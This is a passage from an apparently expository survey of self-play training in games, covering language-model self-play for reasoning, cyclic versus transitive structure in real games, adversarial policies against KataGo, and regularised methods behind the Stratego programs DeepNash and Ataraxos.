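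The model writes out its reasoning and then its move. The winner gets 1 point and the loser −1, and training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. But many games favour one role, so part of each result depends on the role, not on how well the model played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average result for each role in each game and subtracts it. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without separate averages, the models stopped writing any reasoning after about 200 training steps, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse".

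With them, the average score of a four-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn's game alone raised it to 43.4%. Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents, whose habits the model could learn to exploit without improving in general.

Scoring both roles can also cancel the learning signal entirely. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this for one setup in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model reads a payoff table and writes down a strategy for each player. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers, subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the spread, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. The signal cancels if the program scores every answer twice, once in each role, and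 puts all the scores in one group.

If two answers score 0.5 and −0.2 for the row player, they score −0.5 and 0.2 for the column player. The four scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.38, so the first answer's score normalizes to +1.31 in one role and −1.31 in the other. Training then raises and lowers that answer's probability by equal amounts, and the second answer's scores cancel in the same way. This happens in every batch, however good or bad the answers are. If training also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, only that penalty changes the model.

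SPIRAL avoids this problem because the two players write different texts, and each text gets only its own player's result. Nie and colleagues note that their proof doesn't apply when the two roles use separate copies of the model or separate groups for the scores.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps SPIRAL's games and single shared model but changes the reward. GPT-4 grades the reasoning in a sample of the games. The result of the game is multiplied by a grade from 0 to 1 for how abstract the reasoning is, so a lucky win with a rule of thumb such as "king beats queen" may count for nothing. GPT-4 also grades, from −1 to 1, whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn, and a fifth of this grade is added to the score. The two players' rewards then no longer add up to zero, so the usual guarantees for zero-sum games wouldn't apply even to the average strategy.

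Feng and colleagues report that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, rose from 10% to 20%, or from three problems to six. They also ran SPIRAL's own code and got 45% on another competition, the AMC, below the untrained model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on that test. Such gains evidently vary a lot between runs or test conditions.

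*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of games. One language model writes new games inside fixed templates, and a second model programs each game again from its description. Li and colleagues reject a game if the two versions ever disagree about the outcome. This produced 26 new games and, with variations in rules, size and notation, 336 variants in all. In training, a larger model first plays the games against itself, and a smaller model imitates it. The smaller model then plays against a copy of itself.

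The two seats' results in a zero-sum game always average to zero, so GAMESMITH also scores each seat separately. With hundreds of variants, the model plays each one too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. Li and colleagues instead combine the results of other recent games of the same variant and seat with a prediction based on all the variants. They weight the two equally in their main runs.

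The small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% through imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. Most of the gain came from copying the larger model. When SPIRAL's running averages replaced the new estimate, self-play reached only 62.7%, and the scores usually peaked within 40 steps and then fell well below the starting point.

The main experiments in these three projects measure benchmark scores and, in some cases, play in unfamiliar games. Neither would reveal whether a model's strategy cycles. A model that cycled in poker might still get better at mathematics, and a fall in benchmark scores could have other causes. A direct test would match each saved version of the model against all earlier ones, as in the AlphaStar experiments. In Kuhn's game, a program could also estimate the model's exploitability by sampling its decisions many times at each of the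 twelve information sets.

Nie and colleagues removed the opponent from training, which eliminates the cycles caused by adapting to the latest opponent. Their program calculates how exploitable the model's pair of strategies is and rewards the model for being close to equilibrium. The reward is one minus the ratio of NashConv to twice the payoff range. In rock-paper-scissors, the model would earn 0.5 if both players always chose rock, 0.875 if both chose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and 1 at equilibrium.

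The model trained on tables with two or three actions per player. Nie and colleagues then tested it on unfamiliar tables with five, counting the best of four answers. It came close to equilibrium in 37% of games, up from 2% before training. The 37% is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%. Imitating the output of an exact solver worked better, at 61%. Both methods almost always failed on random tables with twelve actions per player.

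## Measuring how cyclic real games are, from 2018

Training a large population of agents takes a lot of computing power, and a game with few cycles may not need one. In 2018, David Balduzzi and three co-authors extended the Elo rating system to represent cycles. Researchers have since measured how much of a game's results a single rating per player can explain, in small board games, StarCraft, human chess and Kuhn poker. Most games people play for fun look largely transitive among strong players, but one of the strongest Go programs loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

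### Splitting results into skill and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, the score is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's average score against all the others is zero, so its wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others.

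Suppose program A wins 75% of its games against B, B wins 75% against C, and C wins 60% against A, with no draws. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, A averages +0.5 against B, B averages +0.5 against C, and C averages +0.2 against A.

| | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| **B** | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| **C** | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

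A player's rating is its average score, including the zero against itself. Subtracting the rating differences from the results leaves the cyclic part.

| | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| C against A | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 0.4. With three players, the remainder always has this form, though the stake may be zero. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the results (0.06 + 0.48 = 0.54), so the cyclic remainder accounts for 89% of the total.

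The same subtraction works for any number of players. If $f(v)$ is player $v$'s average score, the remainder is $\phi(v, w) - f(v) + f(w)$. When we average over all opponents $w$, the first two terms cancel and the last becomes zero, because every win is someone else's loss. The ratings, and therefore the split between ratings and remainder, depend on which players are included.

### What an Elo rating misses

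Elo ratings can't represent the remainder. If the three programs play each other equally often, the best-fitting ratings place A about 35 points above B and B about 35 above C. These ratings predict that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55%, and A beats C 60%, but A actually loses 60% of its games against C.

Adding a copy of an existing player can also change the ranking, a weakness that *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes. If a second copy of C joins the three programs, B wins 58% of its games and A only 52%, so B moves to the top even though A still beats B three times in four. The rankings in the first computer poker competition similarly depended on which programs entered.

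The equilibrium of the results table doesn't have this problem. It gives A and C probability 5/12 each and B probability 1/6. If a second copy of C were added, the two copies would split C's 5/12, and the probabilities of A and B wouldn't change.

Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games in which player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 crushes player 3. If the win rates are 55%, 55% and 95%, Elo ranks player 2 first and predicts that player 2 will beat player 1 61% of the time. Elo assumes that skill gaps add up, so if player 1 is above player 2 and player 2 is far above player 3, player 1 should be even further above player 3.

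Their remedy gives each player two numbers, a strength $s$ and a consistency $c$. Player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-c_i c_j (s_i - s_j)}}.$$

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce all three results exactly. If every consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so this formula can't describe A, B and C.

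### The disc game

The disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues used to show how a population can stop improving too early, is also their example of a purely cyclic game. Its players are points in a disc. A player's score against one opponent is the negative of its score against the opponent at the mirror-image point across the centre. If players are spread evenly over the disc, each player averages zero, so all the ratings are zero and the remainder is the whole game.

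The same game can look completely transitive with a different set of players. A player beats anyone less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Three players 120 degrees apart therefore beat each other in a circle, but among players at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, each beats those at larger angles. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, the game is fully cyclic if the players surround the centre and fully transitive if they don't.

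Any results table is a sum of disc games, and they also proved that at most one of these is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest disc game is transitive, so a game they call transitive can still have cycles from its smaller disc games.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy share a common shape. Its height represents skill, and its width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level. They argue that such games need a skill component, so that practice is worthwhile, and a variety of playing styles that counter one another. They expect style to matter less as players approach perfect play, which makes the top narrow. The bottom is also narrow, because few strategies lose to everyone.

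"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" first proves that very long cycles exist in games where players can exchange messages through their moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Suppose each strategy has its own number, which it spells out early in the game through the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Both players then look up the winner in a table agreed on in advance, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including one enormous cycle. The order of 180 stones can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for any pattern of wins among 47 strategies.

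Nobody plays like this, so Czarnecki and colleagues also tested nine actual games. Eight were small enough for search programs to handle:

- Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Hex on a 3×3 board
- Connect Four
- tic-tac-toe, and a version in which making a line loses.

For each of the first eight games, the researchers created 2,000 players by varying how far the programs searched and the random seed, and they included players that tried to lose. About 1,000 remained on average after they removed duplicates. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used results from AlphaStar's league.

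They measured cycles in two ways. The first counts the three-step cycles through each player. If $M$ is a table with a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of $M^3$ gives these counts. This doesn't work for longer cycles, because higher powers also count routes that visit the same player twice.

The second method, Nash clustering, finds an equilibrium of the results table and puts every player the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then repeats the process on the remaining players. In a transitive game, each cluster contains one player. Rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three, and a fourth move that lost to all of them would form a second cluster.

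In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the weakest and strongest strategies. In Blotto, however, they kept growing all the way to the strongest strategies. Swapping the areas doesn't change Blotto, so the best players have to spread their choices over every rearrangement of a plan.

### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a population contains a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats every member belongs to a better cluster. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three. A learner that only has to beat its latest strategy could keep circling through rock, paper and scissors, but only the fourth move beats every member of a population that contains all three.

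The test started with the weakest players in each results table. Each step replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size that differed between games, training reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. The disc game cycled at every population size, while a game that followed Elo's formula needed a population of only one to reach the strongest players.

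This suggests that a program that starts out strong needs fewer opponents, because the clusters above it are smaller. A program can get a strong start by imitating human games or searching ahead. But a programmer can't use the theorem to work out how many opponents to keep, because finding the size of the largest cluster would require going through the whole game.

### Cycles in human chess

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021). They collected more than a billion game records from the websites Lichess and FICS and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy and averaged the results between bands over both colors.

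Both measures peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700 in every year Sanjaya and colleagues studied. Most players' ratings fall in this range, and many players get stuck there. The researchers suggest the number of counter-strategies may be one reason. A population of 50 was enough for training to reach the top.

This method gives only weak support for the spinning top. When no game existed between two bands, it filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't contain a cycle. Games are rare at very high and very low ratings, so the ends of the scale would look more transitive even if they weren't. Averaging over everyone in a band also hides cycles between individuals. Neighbouring bands are nearly equal in strength, so a lower band can beat a higher one by chance and create a false cycle.

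Bertrand and colleagues treated each player separately. They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, and 1.7 million games from StarCraft tournaments. The chess results were fully transitive when they counted only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft was less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games.

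This doesn't contradict the chess study, because the two groups of players barely overlap. The filter may also affect the result, since people who play each other 80 times are probably close in strength and enjoy the match-up, and may not be typical even of elite players.

### The sampling objection

All these measurements depend on which strategies were sampled. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move.

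The StarCraft results are the most open to doubt. AlphaStar's agents never try to lose, so Czarnecki and colleagues would have expected a cone rather than a spinning top. They explain that the earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose because all later ones trained to beat them. In their view, the results describe AlphaStar's league more than StarCraft itself.

They also studied a game they had invented to have the spinning-top shape, using all of its strategies instead of a sample. On each turn, a player flips a single bit, leaves it alone or ends the game by naming its value, and naming it correctly wins. With three turns each, there are only 161 strategies, which together form a spinning top with clusters of up to 40.

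For the board games, the sample consisted of search programs that differed in depth and random seed, none of them trained to beat a particular player. Such a sample could easily miss a strange strategy that defeats only the strongest programs. Researchers who looked for such a strategy in Go on a full-sized board found one.

### The opponent that beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Before each move it looks ahead through a number of positions, counted in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it.

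Wang and colleagues' adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against an early version, and they switched to stronger versions and longer searches as its win rate rose.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing at the wrong moment, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a rule against early passing.

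Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired version, using 14% of KataGo's budget. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically expects to win with more than 99% confidence until just before the capture. (The attack's name, "cyclic", refers to this ring, not to a cycle of wins.)

The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the original version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a home computer. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946, close to the maximum of 1.

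Human amateurs beat this adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals. Nash clustering applied to KataGo, the adversary and an amateur would put all three in the top cluster, each with about a third of the weight.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Players have since used ring attacks against other strong programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Golaxy, according to the project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

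Wang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the idea that play becomes mostly transitive at high skill. The spinning top might still describe games between players of similar strength, since the adversary is weak by any ordinary standard. But the cycle includes a program far stronger than any human, and a ranking based on ordinary opponents did not reveal the cycle. Both players see the whole board in Go, so a perfect player would have no such weakness, and KataGo is evidently further from perfect play than one would expect from its results.

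### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The existing adversary soon stopped winning. Wang's team and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) kept training new adversaries against the repaired versions. The table shows how often the adversaries won with ring attacks.

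| KataGo version | Repair | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | training games that start from rings | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | the same, for longer | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | the same, with positions from newer attacks | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Separate experiment | nine rounds against new adversaries | – | 42% at 65,536 |

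The rates also depend on how long each adversary trained, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the 27% figure.

In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Each new KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries when it could search, so the training wasn't cycling, but KataGo kept losing to new ring formations. An adversary that had never met the intermediate versions beat the final one in 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of that version's computing budget. The rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*.

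Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from capturing one back. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though this attack weakened faster with more search than the ring attacks did.

Tseng and colleagues first suspected that the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself is unlikely to explore positions that both evaluate wrongly.

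*ResTNet* (2024) did better with a hybrid of the two network types, which significantly reduced the original adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. But KataGo's first repairs also worked against that adversary, and then someone trained a new one that beat them.

KataGo's training site added a very strong new network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks. Better ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games between KataGo's own networks. The developers mix many networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but these games can't expose a flaw that all the networks share. The attack results in the table stop at the May 2024 version, so it is an open question whether a newly trained adversary would beat the 2026 networks.

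### The evidence for poker

The one-bet poker game is small enough to split by hand. Besides Timid, Sceptic and Wild, there is a fourth plan, here called Rash, which always bluffs with a jack and always folds to a bet. The table gives each plan's average winnings in chips over two hands, one in each seat.

| | Timid | Sceptic | Wild | Rash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timid** | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
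| **Sceptic** | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wild** | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | +1 | +1/4 |
| **Rash** | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings account for 18% of the squared scores, and the cyclic part for the other 82%. Wild has the highest rating but loses to Sceptic. Without Rash, all the averages would be zero and the game would be entirely cyclic, so in poker too, the split depends on the sample.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested Kuhn poker, a three-card game, using all 64 fixed plans, and found that its shape resembled Blotto's more than a spinning top. They estimated each result from 100 simulated hands, so luck could have turned some ties into narrow wins. Bertrand and colleagues found that their method improved on Elo's predictions more in games like Kuhn poker and Blotto than in largely transitive games, which also suggests that Kuhn poker has a strong cyclic part.

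Both studies of Kuhn's game used fixed plans, but good poker programs randomise. A program that plays an equilibrium mixture can't lose on average to anyone in two-player poker, so cycles among fixed plans don't imply cycles among the best programs. There is much less evidence about full hold'em. In the 2006 competition, three programs beat each other in a circle, while Hyperborean beat them all. That would fit the spinning-top shape, but four programs are far too few to establish the shape of the game.

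## Regularised self-play with neural networks, from 2020

Counterfactual regret minimisation and the population methods reach a strong strategy by averaging or mixing past ones, which is awkward when each strategy is a large neural network. Regularisation removes the need for an average by changing the rewards so that the current strategy stops cycling. The changed rewards penalise the learner for departing from a reference strategy. Perolat and colleagues developed this method in the same 2020 paper that extended the recurrence theorem to games with hidden cards. Five years later, a program trained with this kind of regularisation beat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with far more hidden information than poker.

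### Changing the rewards

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' current strategies, $\mu$ and $\nu$ their reference strategies, and $\tau$ the strength of the pull. If the first player chooses action $a$ and the second chooses $b$, the first player's reward changes from $r(a,b)$ to

$$r(a,b) - \tau\ln\frac{x(a)}{\mu(a)} + \tau\ln\frac{y(b)}{\nu(b)}.$$

The second player gets the negative of this, so the game is still zero-sum. Suppose the reference shows heads half the time and a player shows heads 90% of the time. That player loses $0.59\tau$ on each head and gains $1.61\tau$ on each tail, an average loss of $0.37\tau$ per round. An action becomes less rewarding as a player chooses it more often, which slows the players down before they overshoot.

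In the ordinary game, players who follow the replicator equation stay at a constant distance $D$ from an equilibrium that uses every action. With the penalty, the players' gains and losses from the game itself still cancel, but the pull leaves something over. If $D$ now measures the distance to the equilibrium of the modified game, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\tau\,(D + D'),$$

where $D'$ is the same distance with the current and equilibrium strategies swapped. $D'$ is never negative, so $D$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$. With $\tau = 0.5$, it halves at least every 1.4 time units.

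### Where the players end up

The players now converge, but to the equilibrium of the modified game. In rock-paper-scissors with an even reference, this matches the original equilibrium, because the reference is already that equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues illustrated the general case, in which the two equilibria differ, with a lopsided version of matching pennies. The first player wins 1 point if both players show heads, wins 10 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads 11/13 of the time, or 84.6%. With an even reference and the three regularisation strengths they used, the players settle at the following points.

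| Strength $\tau$ | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | NashConv in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true equilibrium) | 84.6% | 84.6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 89.2% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 90.2% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 43.1% | 63.2% | 3.19 |

Strong regularisation makes play converge quickly, but to a poor strategy. When regularisation is weak, the second player moves away from the 50% reference. The first player incurs a penalty for showing heads more than half the time, so it does this only if heads has a higher payoff than tails before the penalty. For that to happen, the second player must show heads more than 84.6% of the time.

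Letting $\tau$ fade to zero can remove the error, but the force that stops the cycling then fades too. Perolat and colleagues instead keep $\tau$ constant and move the reference. They solve the modified game, make the solution the new reference, and solve again. With $\tau = 1$, the matching-pennies players move as follows.

| Round | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | Distance $D$ to the true equilibrium | NashConv |
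|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.528 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 90.2% | 0.092 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 91.5% | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 87.9% | 87.4% | 0.008 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 86.9% | 83.9% | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 84.9% | 83.4% | 0.0006 | 0.17 |

Perolat and colleagues proved that in each round, $D$ falls by at least the distance the strategies have moved. In this example the two amounts are equal. The process can therefore stop only when the solution is the same as the reference, where the penalty is zero and the strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

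NashConv can still rise for a while, as it does in round 3. The first player's probability of playing heads overshoots 84.6%, and in this game playing heads slightly too often loses 5.5 times as much as playing it too rarely by the same amount. Stopping after round 3 would therefore give a more exploitable pair of strategies than stopping after round 2.

### Kuhn and Leduc poker

In poker, the penalty applies at every information set. Perolat and colleagues gave two versions. The first divides the penalty by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that information set, which keeps the guaranteed rate at $\tau$. These probabilities can be tiny, so a program that learns from sampled hands would have to handle huge, erratic numbers. The second, for two-player zero-sum games, skips the division and adds each player's penalty to the opponent's reward. Its guaranteed rate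 is lower because it is multiplied by the smallest of those probabilities.

Their proof that the moving reference reaches a true equilibrium assumes that every equilibrium uses every action at every information set, but they conjectured that the result holds in general. Kuhn's three-card game doesn't meet this condition, but they still used it to illustrate both methods without a neural network. In the second method, they moved the reference every 40,000 steps.

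In Leduc hold'em, the neural networks did best when the regularisation strength started at $\tau = 1$ and decayed to 0.05, which brought NashConv down to 0.10. Neural fictitious self-play had reached 0.12, and the methods in OpenSpiel, a standard software library for game research, got no lower than 0.2. Training could diverge when the final strength was small. When the strength stayed constant and the reference moved every 75,000 steps, the method converged even at very high strength, so the exact value mattered less.

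### DeepNash

Stratego is a much larger game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and then moves them one at a time. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them, and usually the higher-ranked piece captures the lower. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. There are about $10^{66}$ possible starting arrangements for a pair of players, so the search methods that worked in poker, which track every hand an opponent could hold, are infeasible.

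Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the program DeepNash with the moving reference. The regularisation strength was 0.2 throughout. The reference was updated every 10,000 training steps for about the first hundred updates and every 100,000 steps after that, with a gradual changeover each time. Each step used 768 games, so the run took about 5.5 billion games.

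A network that outputs probabilities in the usual way never gives any legal move a probability of exactly zero, so it occasionally blunders. In a long game, an opponent can shuffle a piece back and forth and wait for a blunder. The DeepMind team therefore finished the training with a rule that drops moves with a probability below 3% and rounds the rest to multiples of 1/32.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and took third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. It had learned to bluff, and in one game it chased an opponent's 8 with a scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the scout were the 10. The opponent brought up a spy, the only piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout.

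These results show that DeepNash was strong, but they give little indication of how close it was to equilibrium. Calculating exploitability in Stratego is infeasible, and DeepNash's opponents had little chance to study it in 50 games over two weeks.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, uses a simpler schedule. The reference, which they call the magnet, stays where it is, and the pull can fade over time. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write its update as

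$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\; \sum_a x(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(x,\mu) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(x,x_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the current value of action $a$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term raises the player's reward. The term with $\tau$ pulls the strategy towards the magnet $\mu$, and the last term keeps it close to the present strategy $x_t$, so a smaller step size $\eta$ gives a smaller change. The solution is

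$$x_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[x_t(a)\,\mu(a)^{\tau\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

If $\tau$ is zero, this is the multiplicative weights rule, which spirals outwards. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors play half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, with a step size of 0.2. Without the magnet, one step leaves the share of rock at 50.0% and lowers the product of the three shares by 0.2%, so the players move slightly outwards. With an even magnet and $\tau = 0.5$, one step lowers the share of rock to 48.4% and raises the product by 2.9%, so the players move inwards.

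For games written as a payoff table, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *NashPG* that the regularisation strength $\tau$ must exceed the step size $\eta$ times a constant that depends on the payoffs. If the regularisation weakens during training, the step size therefore has to shrink with it.

### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) then applied this rule to Stratego in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, trains with a strong pull toward the reference strategy and large steps at first, and reduces both over time. In the part of the game where pieces move, the reference strategy picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random.

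Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also looks ahead while it plays. A separate network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network and plays up to 40 moves onwards from each candidate move, using 1,000 trial continuations. It uses the results to improve its estimates of the moves' values, applies one more magnetic mirror descent step to the current decision, and draws its move from the updated probabilities. This takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

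| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Reference strategy | latest solution, moved at intervals | random play |
| Strength of the pull | constant | fades |
| Training games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Looks ahead during play | no | yes |
| Main result against people | 42 wins in 50 ranked games | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computing for the main training run cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500th as much as DeepNash's. Much of the saving came from a fast simulator, so we can't tell from the table how much the gradually weakening regularisation contributed.

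Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships. The match with Ataraxos lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could exploit any weakness he found in the games that remained. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people who attended the 2025 world championship. These results are better evidence of robustness than DeepNash's record, though one person's 20 games are a weaker test than the trained adversaries that beat KataGo at Go.

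The same team used these methods for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion.

### Ordinary policy gradients

Common policy-gradient methods have terms similar to the three in magnetic mirror descent. A policy-gradient method trains a network by making actions more likely when they turned out better than expected. Common versions, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also reward the network for keeping its choices varied, which has much the same effect as a pull towards an even mixture, and they limit the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore asked why PPO had a poor reputation in games with hidden information. They suspected that researchers had tuned it badly, in particular by using too little regularisation, since a single learner in a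 fixed environment needs much less.

To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly in five games. One is liar's dice, in which two players roll two five-sided dice each and make claims about all four dice. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In one version, a player who tries an occupied cell may try again, and in the other the player loses the turn. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 288 in Leduc hold'em.

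Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods:

- PPO, a variant of it called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent
- neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles
- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation
- the algorithm behind DeepNash.

They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then retrained the best five with ten new random starts. This took 7,000 training runs of ten million steps each. The three policy-gradient methods did about equally well and had the lowest exploitability overall. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and response oracles did well only occasionally, in one version of Hex. Matches between the trained players ranked the methods in a similar order.

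Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are closely related, and they tested only one version of each rival method, although dozens of variants of response oracles exist. Early experiments suggested that every method would keep improving after ten million steps, so longer training might change the ranking of the methods. Sokota, Vinitsky and Gabriele Farina worked on both this study and Ataraxos, and the team was tuning methods that it expected to lose, which is partly why it published its code and all its results.

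Results from a larger game give some support. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. They used plain policy-gradient self-play and rewarded the program only for winning. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it topped all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

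Straka and colleagues found that the strongest version used a moving average of the network's parameters. Sokota and colleagues found that a moving average did at least as well as the latest network, and that its results varied less from run to run. The averaging smooths out noise from recent training steps, but it doesn't produce the average strategy of fictitious play or regret minimisation.

### Proofs for games with hidden information

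Rudolph and colleagues' evidence is experimental, and proofs for such games came gradually. In *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) combined optimistic steps with regularisation that weakens over time. They proved that NashConv for the current strategies falls roughly as $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, even if the game has many equilibria. But their method goes through the whole game in each round, which a program learning from sampled games can't do.

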